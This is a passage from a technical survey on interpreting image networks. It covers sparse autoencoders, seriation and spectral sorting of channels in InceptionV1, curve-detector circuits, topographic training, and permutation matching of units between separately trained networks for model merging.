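A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that looks for more features than there are units, as in the example of three features in two units. It approximates the activations x of a layer at one image position by

```
x  ≈  b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …
```

Each d is the direction of a feature, each f is its strength, and b is a constant. Training reduces the approximation error together with a penalty on the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given input. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe such methods as a promising alternative to single-neuron explanations, which superposition can undermine. They compare the two approaches in perception experiments.

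Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as channels. Earlier researchers had found channels that each respond most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no channel. The autoencoder found features that respond to curves at several of these missing orientations. An analyst who sorts the curve channels by orientation will therefore see gaps at orientations that the layer as a whole does represent.

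Some channels split into simpler features. One channel that responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Another, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an error by the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger. This is consistent with an error, but it also means that the penalty partly determines how the channel splits. Gorton presents these cases as examples and did not systematically test how common they are.

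The results also include some evidence in favour of units. Rotating all the activations and feature directions together does not change the approximation error or the penalty, so the training objective does not favour unit axes. Several of the curve features still closely match known curve channels, which suggests that the network uses some channels as separate detectors.

Other features spread over large parts of a layer. From its fourth layer on, InceptionV1 divides each layer into parallel branches with different filter sizes. Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches, assuming each feature would stay within one. When she trained another on a whole layer, the most specialised feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with five-by-five filters. Some features had almost none there, and many seemed spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most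 concentrated.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to five later layers. Its autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. In one layer, features for animal parts had between 40% and 60% of their weight in the five-by-five branch, while colour features had much of theirs in a branch with one-by-one filters. Bozoukov takes this as evidence that branches specialise, which is reasonable given that the five-by-five branch is relatively small. The paper is short and relies on selected examples. But if these shares are typical, about half of an animal-part feature's weight lies outside its main branch, and reordering that branch's channels cannot affect it.

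## Sorting channels in trained image networks

Reordering channels can put similar ones next to each other, where an analyst may notice what they have in common, but it cannot separate features that share units. Finding an order that places similar items together is called the seriation problem. It comes from archaeology, where Robinson described it in 1951 as a way to date graves. Graves from the same period tend to contain the same kinds of objects, so an order that puts graves with similar contents next to each other is probably chronological.

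The starting point is a table A of similarities between pairs of items. For channels, the similarities could come from their weights or from their responses to images. The goal is an order in which similarity falls, or at least never rises, as two items get further apart in the list. Fogel, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Convex Relaxations for Permutation Problems*, show that for suitable tables this is the same as solving a minimisation problem called 2-SUM:

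```
minimise   Σ Aᵢⱼ (πᵢ − πⱼ)²      over all orderings π
```

Here πᵢ is the position of item i in the list, and we count each pair once. Separating two very similar items adds a large penalty, so the best order keeps them together.

2-SUM is a case of the quadratic assignment problem, which Koopmans and Beckmann introduced in 1957 for placing facilities at a fixed set of locations. The goal is to minimize the sum, over all pairs of facilities, of the flow between them times the distance between their locations. Laurent and Seminaroti (2014), in *The quadratic assignment problem is easy for Robinsonian matrices with Toeplitz structure*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even getting within a constant factor of the minimum is hard. The easy cases in their title include 2-SUM for any table with a perfect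 serial order. The hard cases are tables with only an approximate order, which is presumably all that real channels have.

If we allow only permutations, descrambling is a quadratic assignment problem too, with SSᵀ as the flows and DᵀD as the distances. Fogel and colleagues point out that a matrix is a permutation exactly when it is both orthogonal and doubly stochastic (no negative entries, and every row and column adds up to 1). Of these two conditions, descrambling keeps only orthogonality, while Fogel and colleagues keep only double stochasticity.

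### Sorting by an eigenvector

The usual shortcut, which Atkins, Boman and Hendrickson published in 1998, gives each item a real number instead of a place in the list, then sorts the items by those numbers. Suppose four units form a chain C–A–D–B, in which neighbours have similarity 1 and all other pairs have similarity 0. If the program stores them in the order A, B, C, D, then A and C are two places apart, A and D three, and B and D two, so the 2-SUM objective is 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. In the order of the chain, it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

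Let f be the list of real numbers. We require them to add up to zero and their squares to add up to 1, because otherwise we could give every unit the same number at no cost. The minimum then comes from an eigenvector of the Laplacian matrix, which has each unit's total similarity on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's similarity elsewhere:

```
        A    B    C    D
A       2    0   −1   −1
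B       0    1    0   −1
C      −1    0    1    0
D      −1   −1    0    2
```

The smallest eigenvalue is 0 and belongs to the constant vector, which the conditions exclude. The next smallest is 0.586, and its eigenvector, the Fiedler vector, is (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271). Sorting the entries from largest to smallest puts the units in the order C, A, D, B, which restores the chain. Negating the eigenvector gives an equally good solution with the order reversed, so the method does not determine which end comes first.

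The four sorted values are samples from half a cosine wave. Recanati, Kerdreux and d'Aspremont (2018), in *Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering*, explain that points spaced evenly along any curve with two ends produce approximately the same shape. Because chains in general produce this shape, a cosine in a plot of the sorted entries does not show what the units compute.

### When sorting fails

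Atkins and colleagues proved that the shortcut recovers a perfect order if one exists, if the second-smallest eigenvalue occurs only once, and if no two entries of the Fiedler vector are equal.

A ring does not meet the condition on the eigenvalue. If we add a similarity of 1 between C and B, the two ends of the chain, the eigenvalues become 0, 2, 2 and 4. With the units numbered in order round the ring, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenvectors for the second-smallest eigenvalue, and so is any mixture of them. Sorting by the first vector leaves two opposite units tied in the middle. Sorting by a mixture such as (0.87, 0.5, −0.87, −0.5) gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, which places units 2 and 4 side by side even though they are opposite each other on the ring. Other mixtures give other orders. *The seriation problem in the presence of a double Fiedler value* (2022) proposes a graphical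 method and a randomised algorithm to list the orders that can occur in such cases.

Using both eigenvectors as coordinates solves the problem for a ring. The four units then lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and sorting them by angle recovers their order around the ring, but not the starting point or direction. Recanati and colleagues prove that this works for a circulant table whose similarities never rise with distance around the ring.

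They also tested both methods with noise by building tables for 500 items in a known order, shuffling the items and adding random numbers to every entry. For items on a line, the improved method, which used several eigenvectors, still recovered almost the whole order at noise levels that halved the basic method's score. The basic method also failed on DNA fragments from a bacterium, because repeated sequences make fragments from distant parts of the genome look alike. A channel that responds to several unrelated features could cause the same problem, since it resembles channels in several groups.

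Sorting produces an order from any table, even one filled with random numbers. A sorted picture of a network therefore needs supporting evidence that was not used in the sorting.

### Colour and frequency in InceptionV1

Several articles in the Circuits thread, a series that the online journal *Distill* published in 2020 and 2021, sort the channels of InceptionV1. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) sorts the channels of the first two convolutional layers. The second layer has one-by-one filters, so each channel of the first layer connects to each channel of the second through a single weight, and the weights form an ordinary matrix.

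Voss and colleagues took the absolute value of every weight and computed an SVD of the result. One set of singular vectors gives each first-layer channel a position, and the other does the same for the second layer. Channels with nearby positions tend to connect to the same channels, whether the connections are positive or negative. For example, the outgoing weights (3, −3) and (−3, 3) have a dot product of −18, but after taking absolute values it is 18, so the two channels with these weights count as similar.

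The first singular vector separated channels that respond to colour from those that respond to black-and-white patterns. The second appeared to follow frequency (how fine a pattern is). Both orderings also appeared in a version of the network trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. The plot labels, "color?" and "frequency?", are tentative, and the only evidence is visual inspection of the sorted channels. A companion article, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), shows the first-layer filters sorted in much the same way, by the first principal component of their connections to the second layer.

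A small matrix shows how a singular vector can separate two groups. Suppose two colour channels connect only to the first two channels of the next layer, and two black-and-white channels connect only to the other two. The absolute weights are

```
                      to 1   to 2   to 3   to 4
colour                  3      3      0      0
colour                  3      3      0      0
black and white         0      0      2      2
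black and white         0      0      2      2
```

The largest gain is 6, and its singular vector for the first layer is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). Sorting by this vector separates the groups. If we change the 2s to 3s, the two gains are equal and the vector could be any mixture of the two groups' vectors, including (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which does not separate the groups.

The example also shows that the method's ordering can depend on arbitrary weight scales. A matrix without negative entries always has a leading singular vector without mixed signs, so that vector can only rank channels from weakly to strongly connected. In a ReLU network, the scaling symmetry makes the strength of a channel's outgoing weights partly arbitrary. Using this symmetry to double the outgoing weights of both black-and-white channels would give them the largest gain instead. A more uneven rescaling could mix up the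 order. The separation of colour from black and white would be more convincing if it remained after such changes, for instance after giving every channel the same total outgoing weight.

An analyst could also interpret the singular vectors as combinations of channels. *Visualizing Weights* warns against relying on these combinations, because they are no longer aligned with the nonlinear function and they differ between groups of channels. Using a singular vector only to sort the channels changes their order but not the channels themselves.

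### Evidence from branched networks

Some networks divide a layer into branches that cannot exchange information until a later layer joins them. The first two layers of AlexNet have two branches because its designers trained it on two processors. After training, one branch of the first layer contained mostly black-and-white Gabor filters (small striped patterns that detect edges), and the other mostly coarse colour detectors. Voss and colleagues report that the same division appears when they retrain AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other designs, and when they train on photographs of scenes.

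This is a different kind of support for the colour ordering, because nobody sorted these channels. In an ordinary layer, the channels can be put in any order without changing the network's output. In a branched layer, moving one channel to the other branch would change the output, because the branches work with different inputs. Only swapping the two whole branches would leave it the same. The grouping of channels into branches is therefore a property of the network, but which of two identical branches contains the colour channels is arbitrary.

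If frequency is the next largest difference in how channels connect, as the second singular vector suggests, a layer with more than two branches should divide by frequency as well as by colour. Voss and colleagues trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch contained fine black-and-white patterns, another medium and mostly black-and-white ones, the third medium colour patterns, and the last coarse colour patterns. This matches the prediction, though they show only one such network and describe the result cautiously ("this seems like it may be true").

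The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. If the first part of a branch happens to contain a few colour detectors, the second part can build better colour features from them, which makes more colour detectors useful in the first part. Small random differences at the start would then grow during training.

In later layers, the clearest cases come from the branched layers of InceptionV1. The branch with five-by-five filters has 32 of the 256 channels in the first branched layer and 96 of the 480 in the second. Voss and colleagues found that this branch contains all 9 channels in the first branched layer that distinguish black and white from colour, and all 30 channels in the second that are related to curves. They estimate the probability of this happening by chance at less than 10⁻⁸ for the first layer and less than 10⁻²⁰ for the second.

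To get these figures, suppose each channel of a given type lands in a branch at random, with a probability equal to the branch's share of the layer. The shares are 32/256 = 1/8 and 96/480 = 1/5, so

```
 9 of  9 in the branch of 32:     (1/8)⁹    ≈  7.5 × 10⁻⁹
30 of 30 in the branch of 96:     (1/5)³⁰   ≈  1.1 × 10⁻²¹
```

Two channels cannot occupy the same place, so each channel that lands in the branch leaves one fewer place for the next. With this correction, the first probability is 32/256 · 31/255 · … · 24/248, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the second falls to about 1.7 × 10⁻²³.

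The calculation assumes that the types and the branch were fixed in advance, but researchers sorted the channels into types by looking at them and then reported the most striking cases. Even if they had considered 1,000 combinations of type, branch and layer, the chance of finding at least one case as unlikely as the first would be only about 2.5 in a million. It would be a bigger problem if knowing a channel's branch had influenced which type they assigned it.

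A stronger assumption is that the channels are placed independently of one another. Suppose the 30 curve channels came in five groups, and each group always ended up in one branch because its members share parts. The chance that all five groups ended up in the branch of 96 would then be (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. The feedback loop implies that placement is not independent. The tiny probabilities therefore rule out random placement of single channels, which is not very plausible to begin with. They do not explain why channels of one type gather in the same branch.

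Filter size could also explain why curve detectors gather in the five-by-five branch, since a curve takes up space and a five-by-five filter covers more of the image than the three-by-three and one-by-one filters in neighbouring branches. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features at the same scale. If size were the whole explanation, the first layer's curve detectors would also be in its five-by-five branch, and the second layer's colour detectors would be in that layer's five-by-five branch, but neither is the case. This is a good argument that size alone does not determine where features form, but size could still make a branch better suited to some types than to others. A network with equal filter sizes in all branches would separate the effect of filter size from that of branching, as AlexNet does for the first layer. In AlexNet's later layers,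 however, specialisation is so subtle that the researchers found it hard to distinguish from noise.

### Curve detectors in order of orientation

Ordering the channels that detect curves reveals the most about the weights. InceptionV1's fifth layer, which has a 96-channel branch, contains ten of these channels. An analyst can arrange them in a ring by preferred orientation, and do the same for the curve detectors in the previous layer.

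Olah and colleagues show the weights between four curve detectors in one layer and four in the next, with preferred orientations 90 degrees apart. A curve detector in the later layer receives positive weights from the detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation. If we write this as 1 for the same orientation, −1 for the opposite and 0 for the two in between, the weights are

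```
order 0°, 90°, 180°, 270°          order 0°, 180°, 90°, 270°

 1    0   −1    0                   1   −1    0    0
 0    1    0   −1                  −1    1    0    0
−1    0    1    0                   0    0    1   −1
 0   −1    0    1                   0    0   −1    1
```

On the left, each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the matrix is circulant. On the right, both layers are shuffled into the same order. This removes the shift pattern but shows that the circuit splits into two pairs of opposites. A trained network usually stores the two layers in different orders, which can hide both patterns.

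In the real network each entry is a small filter rather than a single number, and the filter turns along with the orientation of the curves. Olah and colleagues express the pattern as

```
weight from a to b   =   weight from T(a) to T(b)
```

where T rotates both features by the same angle. An ordinary convolution has this property for shifts across the image. The circuit therefore has the form of a convolution over orientation, which the network learned without any such constraint in its design. Renumbering the channels reveals it, unlike the convolution over positions, which was in plain view from the start.

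The channels were sorted by the orientations they detect, without using the weights, so the sorting could not have forced the weights into a circulant form. However, Olah and colleagues say they picked these four channels for their clean weights and even spacing. The example shows that such circuits exist in InceptionV1, but other channels may follow the pattern less closely.

Fourier modes describe a circulant matrix, and here they are waves over orientation. The matrix maps the constant vector (1, 1, 1, 1) to zero, so a pattern that excites all four detectors equally has no effect on the next layer. It also removes the fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), which distinguishes the pair at 0° and 180° from the pair at 90° and 270°. The slow waves, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), pass with gain 2, so the circuit transmits only how much more one orientation is present than its opposite. A curve at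 0° that produces (1, 0, 0, 0) in the first layer produces (1, 0, −1, 0) in the next, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

Another circuit, which connects detectors for small coloured patches, has different gains. Olah and colleagues found that a channel receives positive weights from channels for the same hue, negative weights from those for slightly different hues, and weights close to zero from the rest. With five hues evenly spaced around the colour wheel, a row of such a matrix might be (2, −1, 0, 0, −1). The matrix's gain is 0 for the constant vector, 1.38 for the slow waves and 3.62 for the fast ones, so it emphasises differences between neighbouring hues. These channels, too, were chosen for their simple weights, and other channels respond to a wide range of hues.

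### Which methods would find the ring

We can use the four curve detectors to compare the methods for choosing an order. With white inputs, the descrambling criterion gives a total score of 32 to the order 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° and to the seven other orders that start at a different orientation or run in the opposite direction. The remaining 16 orders score 80, so the smoothest permutations are those that keep the detectors in a ring. The best rotation scores even lower, at 16, because it moves one of the slow waves onto the constant mode, but its new units are mixtures of curve detectors. Descrambling with rotations would therefore miss the order that a search over permutations finds.

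Sorting by angle also works. The two leading singular vectors of the matrix are the slow waves, or mixtures of them, and plotting each channel by its entries in these vectors places the four channels on a circle in the right order. Taking absolute values, as Voss and colleagues did, would prevent this. Without signs, the first and third rows both become (1, 0, 1, 0), so the method cannot distinguish a curve detector from its opposite. Absolute values are suitable for finding which channels are connected, but the ring depends on the signs of the connections.

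### Rotating the images

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the curve detectors are rotated copies of one another. They took images that excited one detector, rotated the images in steps and recorded the responses of all ten. Each channel's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation. As one channel stopped responding, the next became active, until the sequence had covered the full circle. Ten channels that detected unrelated features would be unlikely to respond in such a sequence.

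They repeated the test with drawn curves so they could vary orientation and curvature separately. The best drawings excited a channel up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. However, tiny changes to a drawing could alter the responses greatly, so the smooth bell shapes are only an approximation.

The drawn curves also showed gaps in the ring, two large ones on one side and smaller ones on the other. Channels that respond to two different orientations partly fill these gaps, as do the sparse autoencoder features that Gorton found. Because the ten channels are unevenly spaced, their full weight matrix cannot be exactly circulant. At best, each weight depends on the angle between two channels' preferred orientations, and that angle varies between pairs of neighbours.

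*High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies the rotation test to another group of channels, which respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The researchers drew images with one pattern on each half and rotated the whole image.

Olah and colleagues also predicted that if InceptionV1 learns rotated copies because they are useful, a network that must have rotated copies should learn the same kinds of features. They trained one in which half the units came in 16 rotated versions, and it learned counterparts of the curve detectors as well as detectors for boundaries, fur and sharp bends. The network was very inaccurate because they had not tuned it, and they judged the resemblance by eye. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues wrote the weights of a set of curve detectors by hand, based on how they believed the originals work. The handwritten detectors responded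 to drawn curves approximately as the originals did across a range of orientations and curvatures. This is stronger evidence than a sorted picture, because a mistaken account of the weights would probably have produced channels that behaved differently.

### Families that do not fit on a line

An analyst has to find a family of channels before sorting it. Olah and colleagues describe looking through channels one by one. They warn that a member may have slightly different connections from the rest, which an analyst who studies only the shared pattern would miss.

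Some families also vary in more than one way. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so each has both an orientation and a hue. Rotating a detector by 180 degrees swaps the two sides, which has the same effect as moving halfway round the colour wheel. Arranging these channels by similarity therefore requires a two-dimensional chart whose edges join with a twist. A layer stores its channels in a single list, which separates some neighbours on the chart, for example by sorting on orientation and scattering the hues. A permutation of the weight matrix can therefore show only part of this structure at a time.

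Dog-head detectors in the middle layers often come in pairs, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. A pair has only one order, apart from reversal, so the structure lies in which channels are paired.

### Sorting by the shape of the filters

Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, sorted channels for a more modest purpose, to display similar filters together. They were studying the last convolutional layer of several image networks, where the filters have horizontal stripes. Each filter there connects to hundreds of input channels, too many to display. Before sorting, they therefore reduced the input channels to three factors, shown as red, green and blue, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table by adding up a few patterns without negative entries.

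Here the sorting only makes the picture easier to scan. The stripes run across positions within each filter, so they appear in any channel order, unlike the circulant pattern of the curve detectors, which exists only in the relation between channels.

When Petrov and colleagues rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. They suspected that the network uses the stripes to encode height in the image, because most modern designs average the final map over all positions and so lose that information. In a simplified network, removing the averaging step made the stripes disappear. The same change removed them from InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not from VGG-19, so averaging cannot be the only cause. When the simplified network averaged each row but kept the rows separate, the stripes disappeared from the last layer and appeared clearly in the layer before it, which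 surprised the researchers.

### Networks trained with an arrangement

Recent methods give the units a meaningful order during training, so they don't need sorting afterwards. The idea comes from the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells often respond to similar things. These methods assign each unit a fixed place on a flat sheet and add a term to the training objective that rewards similar behaviour in nearby units.

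Unlike seriation, which moves items to suit their similarities, training these networks changes the similarities between units that stay in place. The extra term also removes most of the freedom to reorder units. Swapping two distant units, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged but usually makes the arrangement worse. Only changes that preserve the distances on the sheet, such as flipping it over, leave the whole objective the same.

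The methods differ in what they place on the sheet. *TopoNets* (2025) covers ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and image and language transformers. In the convolutional networks, each filter gets one place, so a channel moves as a whole. In the transformers, each place holds the incoming weights of one unit, and the sheet is as close to square as possible to give the units many neighbours. A layer with 512 units would get a sheet of 16 by 32. *TDSNNs* (2025) gives every unit of a convolutional layer its own coordinates. The units in its networks communicate in brief pulses, and the training term rewards nearby units for responding similarly over short and long periods.

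*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) uses a ResNet-18 trained to give nearby units correlated responses. Its early layers developed pinwheels, points around which the preferred orientation turns smoothly from 0 to 180 degrees. Biologists have found them in the visual cortex of several species. The training term rewards smoothness directly but contains nothing about orientation, so the pinwheels are more informative than the smoothness. However, there are few ways to fit all orientations into a small area of a flat sheet while keeping similar ones together, so some of the resemblance to visual cortex probably comes from geometry.

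The researchers also compared the sheet with recordings from monkeys. They showed 4,000 generated images to both the network and a monkey with a grid of electrodes in its inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They then placed a simulated grid at many positions on the network's sheet and correlated its responses with the monkey's, site by site. This is a harder test than checking whether the sheet looks smooth, because the arrangement has to match data from outside the network.

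*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) extends the approach to a network that processes video, sound and language. The network's three parts share one sheet, and training compares the units' responses across two-second video clips. A trained map transfers each layer's activity to the sheet, so one position on the sheet can combine many of the layer's original units. In this respect, the map is more like a rotation than a permutation.

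We cannot use a map that forms in such a network to infer how the channels of an ordinary network are organised, because the extra term affects both the features the network learns and their positions. *Beyond topography* (2025) reports that this kind of training makes convolutional networks more robust and changes their representations.

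## Matching units between separately trained networks

Two networks trained from different random weights usually have similar channels in different positions. An analyst can therefore also use a permutation to put one network's units in the same order as another's. The target order then comes from a trained network instead of a set of waves or a sorted list. A unit with a close match in the other network is probably not just an accident of one training run.

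### The assignment problem

To match two layers, we show both networks the same images and compute the correlation between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. In a convolutional layer, each correlation covers a channel's responses at all positions. Suppose networks A and B have three units each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
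| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

We want to match every unit exactly once and make the total correlation as large as possible. A1 and B1 are the most correlated pair, but matching them leaves A2 with a weakly correlated match, and the total is at most 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.8. Matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2, the highest total of the six possible matchings.

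This is a linear assignment problem. It is much easier than seriation because the value of a pair does not depend on how the other units are paired. Standard algorithms solve it exactly, even for thousands of units, and can produce a proof that no better matching exists. The proof assigns each unit a number. In the example, these numbers can be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 for A1, A2 and A3, and 0.3, 0 and 0 for B1, B2 and B3. For every pair, the two numbers add up to at least the pair's correlation (for A1 and B1, the sum is 1.1 and the correlation is 0.9). A complete matching uses each of the six units once, so its total correlation cannot exceed the sum of all six numbers, 2.2.

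### How many units find a partner

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, used this method on four networks based on AlexNet. They removed AlexNet's division into branches and trained each network on ImageNet from a different random start. All four reached an accuracy between 58.65% and 58.84%. The table shows how many channels in the first network had no match in the second with a correlation above 0.5.

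| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share without a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The best pairs were nearly identical, but most channels in the last three layers had no match even at the lenient threshold of 0.5 correlation, where one channel accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, gave similar results, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

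Some channels miss their best match because it is already paired with another channel. Li and colleagues also let several channels share a partner, as A1 and A2 would share B1 in the example. Where this changed a channel's partner, the one-to-one match was often much worse. They suggest that one network might use six channels for faces and the other five, so one-to-one matching would pair the sixth with an almost unrelated channel.

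Li and colleagues then stopped requiring one-to-one matches and trained a linear map to predict each channel of one network from all the channels of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. An average of 4.7 channels was enough to predict one channel of the other network in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the three later layers were poor even without the penalty, and they did not know why.

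They conclude that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not always the individual units that span them. For example, suppose one network has a unit for feature a and another for feature b, while a second network has units for the mixtures 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(a − b). If a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each unit in one network has a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value with each unit in the other. No permutation can make these correlations stronger, but a rotation would match the units exactly.

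### Matching weights

Engineers became interested in matching because it can help them merge networks by averaging their weights. Without matching, averaging can change the output even when the two networks are copies that differ only in the order of their units. The two-unit network in the first section gives 25 for the input (3, 1), and so does its copy with the units swapped. If we average their weights, both units get incoming weights 0.5 and 1.5 and outgoing weight 6.5, and the output is 39. If we swap the copy's units back before averaging, the output is still 25.

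Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the units of most networks found by ordinary training can be permuted so that a straight line between two networks' weights crosses no region of high error. The height of any such region is called the loss barrier, and two networks with almost no barrier between them are called linearly mode connected. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested the conjecture with three ways of choosing the permutation.

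The first, activation matching, minimises the squared distance between the two networks' activations. Reordering units does not change either network's total squared activation, so only the products of paired units' activations affect the distance, and each layer is again a linear assignment problem.

The second, weight matching, needs no images. It looks for permutations that make the weights of B overlap with those of A as much as possible. For three weight matrices, the problem is

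```
maximise   ⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩  +  ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩  +  ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩
```

where ⟨M, N⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The middle term contains both permutations, so the best order for one hidden layer depends on the order of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard from three weight matrices on. If we hold P₂ fixed, however, finding P₁ is a linear assignment problem. Their algorithm therefore updates one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes but may miss the best overall solution.

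The third method, the straight-through estimator, searches for the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest error. It produced the best merged networks but took far more computation. The overview *Model Merging* (2026) repeats this assessment.

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-20 had clear barriers at their usual widths. But after weight matching, the barriers shrank as the networks became wider, and the barrier between wide enough ResNet-20 networks vanished. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

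These results support the conjecture for wide networks on small images. Testing it elsewhere is difficult because a failed search does not rule out a suitable permutation, and VGG-16 has about 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ permutations, too many to check them all. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation can connect, but training would not normally find them. The researchers suspect that permutations are only part of the explanation, and that more general linear relations connect the activations of narrow networks.

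Most of the evidence also concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that this evidence does not establish the stronger claim that a single permutation of each network would connect it with all the others. If all networks contained the same units, those units could be put in the same order in every network. The paper reports that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider, and presents this as the first evidence that the stronger claim may hold under some conditions.

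### Aligning the leading directions

Ito and colleagues (2024) found that two networks' weights remain far apart after weight matching, which would not happen if the method worked by pairing nearly identical units. Matching reduced the distance by about 7% for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and by 18% to 20% for fully connected networks. A standard approximation for nearby networks predicted barriers of about 3.0 for VGG-11 and 7.5 for ResNet-20, but the actual barriers were about 0.04 and 0.17.

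Their explanation uses the SVD. Separately trained networks had nearly the same gains in each hidden layer, so the main difference was in their input and output directions. For one layer, the overlap that weight matching maximises is

```
Σ  sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ · (uᵢᴬ · P uⱼᴮ) · (vᵢᴬ · P′ vⱼᴮ)
```

where s stands for the gains, u for the output directions and v for the input directions. P reorders the layer's outputs, P′ reorders its inputs, and the sum covers every pair of directions from the two networks. If both networks have gains 10 and 1, aligning the leading directions adds 100 to the score, while aligning the others adds only 1. Weight matching therefore gives priority to the directions with large gains. These matter most for the output, because the signals entering a hidden layer lie mostly along its leading input directions.

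Ito and colleagues extended the analysis to convolutional layers, but the alignment there was modest. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, unmatched networks scored close to 0, and matched VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks scored at most about 0.2. Larger gains went with better alignment.

Aligning directions with a permutation does not show that individual units match. The vectors (3, 1, −1, −3) and (−1, 3, −3, 1) are perpendicular, yet a permutation makes them identical because they contain the same numbers. Qiu and Suda's sorted weight lists suggest that two unrelated directions in a wide layer can also contain nearly the same numbers. A permutation could then align them almost perfectly even if no unit had a counterpart in the other network. Aligning several directions at once, on both sides of a layer, is harder and therefore better evidence of a shared structure, though that structure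 could still consist of directions rather than single units.

Activation matching aligned the leading directions in much the same way, but the straight-through estimator did not. For VGG-11, it gave a barrier of 0.06 with an alignment score of only 0.04, and the distance between the networks hardly changed. When Ito and colleagues matched two networks to a third, the barrier between the first two was lower with weight matching than with the straight-through estimator. This makes sense if weight matching finds something common to all three networks, while the straight-through estimator finds a low-barrier path specific to one pair.

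### Low barriers without matching units

Widening a network could lower the barrier by making matched units more alike or by making averaging less harmful. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, separated these explanations by measuring the correlation between matched units as they widened ResNet-20 in steps, up to 32 times its usual width. The barrier fell, but the average correlation hardly changed.

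The barrier also fell with width without any matching of units. Even averaging a trained network with a random one did less damage in wider networks, which suggests that wide networks tolerate other weights as a kind of noise. At all but the narrowest width, the matched units of two untrained networks correlated more strongly than those of two trained networks. Units can therefore correlate without any training, presumably because both networks receive the same images, so a moderate correlation is weak evidence of a shared learned feature.

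In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) merged wide networks without first matching their units. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost when the weights of two networks were averaged.

| Network | Width | Without matching | With weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 | 7.0 |
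| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 | 5.1 |

For the two convolutional networks, the average loss was smaller without matching, but results varied considerably between runs. Random permutations also preserved high accuracy.

The proposed explanation is that the two networks barely interfere with each other, rather than that their units match. Each network's weights have a few dominant directions, and in a wide layer these hardly overlap with the other network's. Each network's weights then have little effect on the other's signals, so the merged network carries both sets of signals. Averaging halves each set at every layer, which would shrink the outputs of a ten-layer network by a factor of 1,024. This does not change which label has the highest score, but it makes the network's confidence too low, so the experimenters rescaled the outputs before measuring the loss. With weaker weight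 decay, the weights had more large directions and the effect disappeared.

A low barrier therefore has at least two possible causes. The units of the two networks may correspond, or the networks may be able to share a set of weights without interfering. Only a direct comparison of units can distinguish these causes. The experiments without matching used small images, so it is unclear how wide an ImageNet network would need to be to show the same effect.

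### Alignment by rotation

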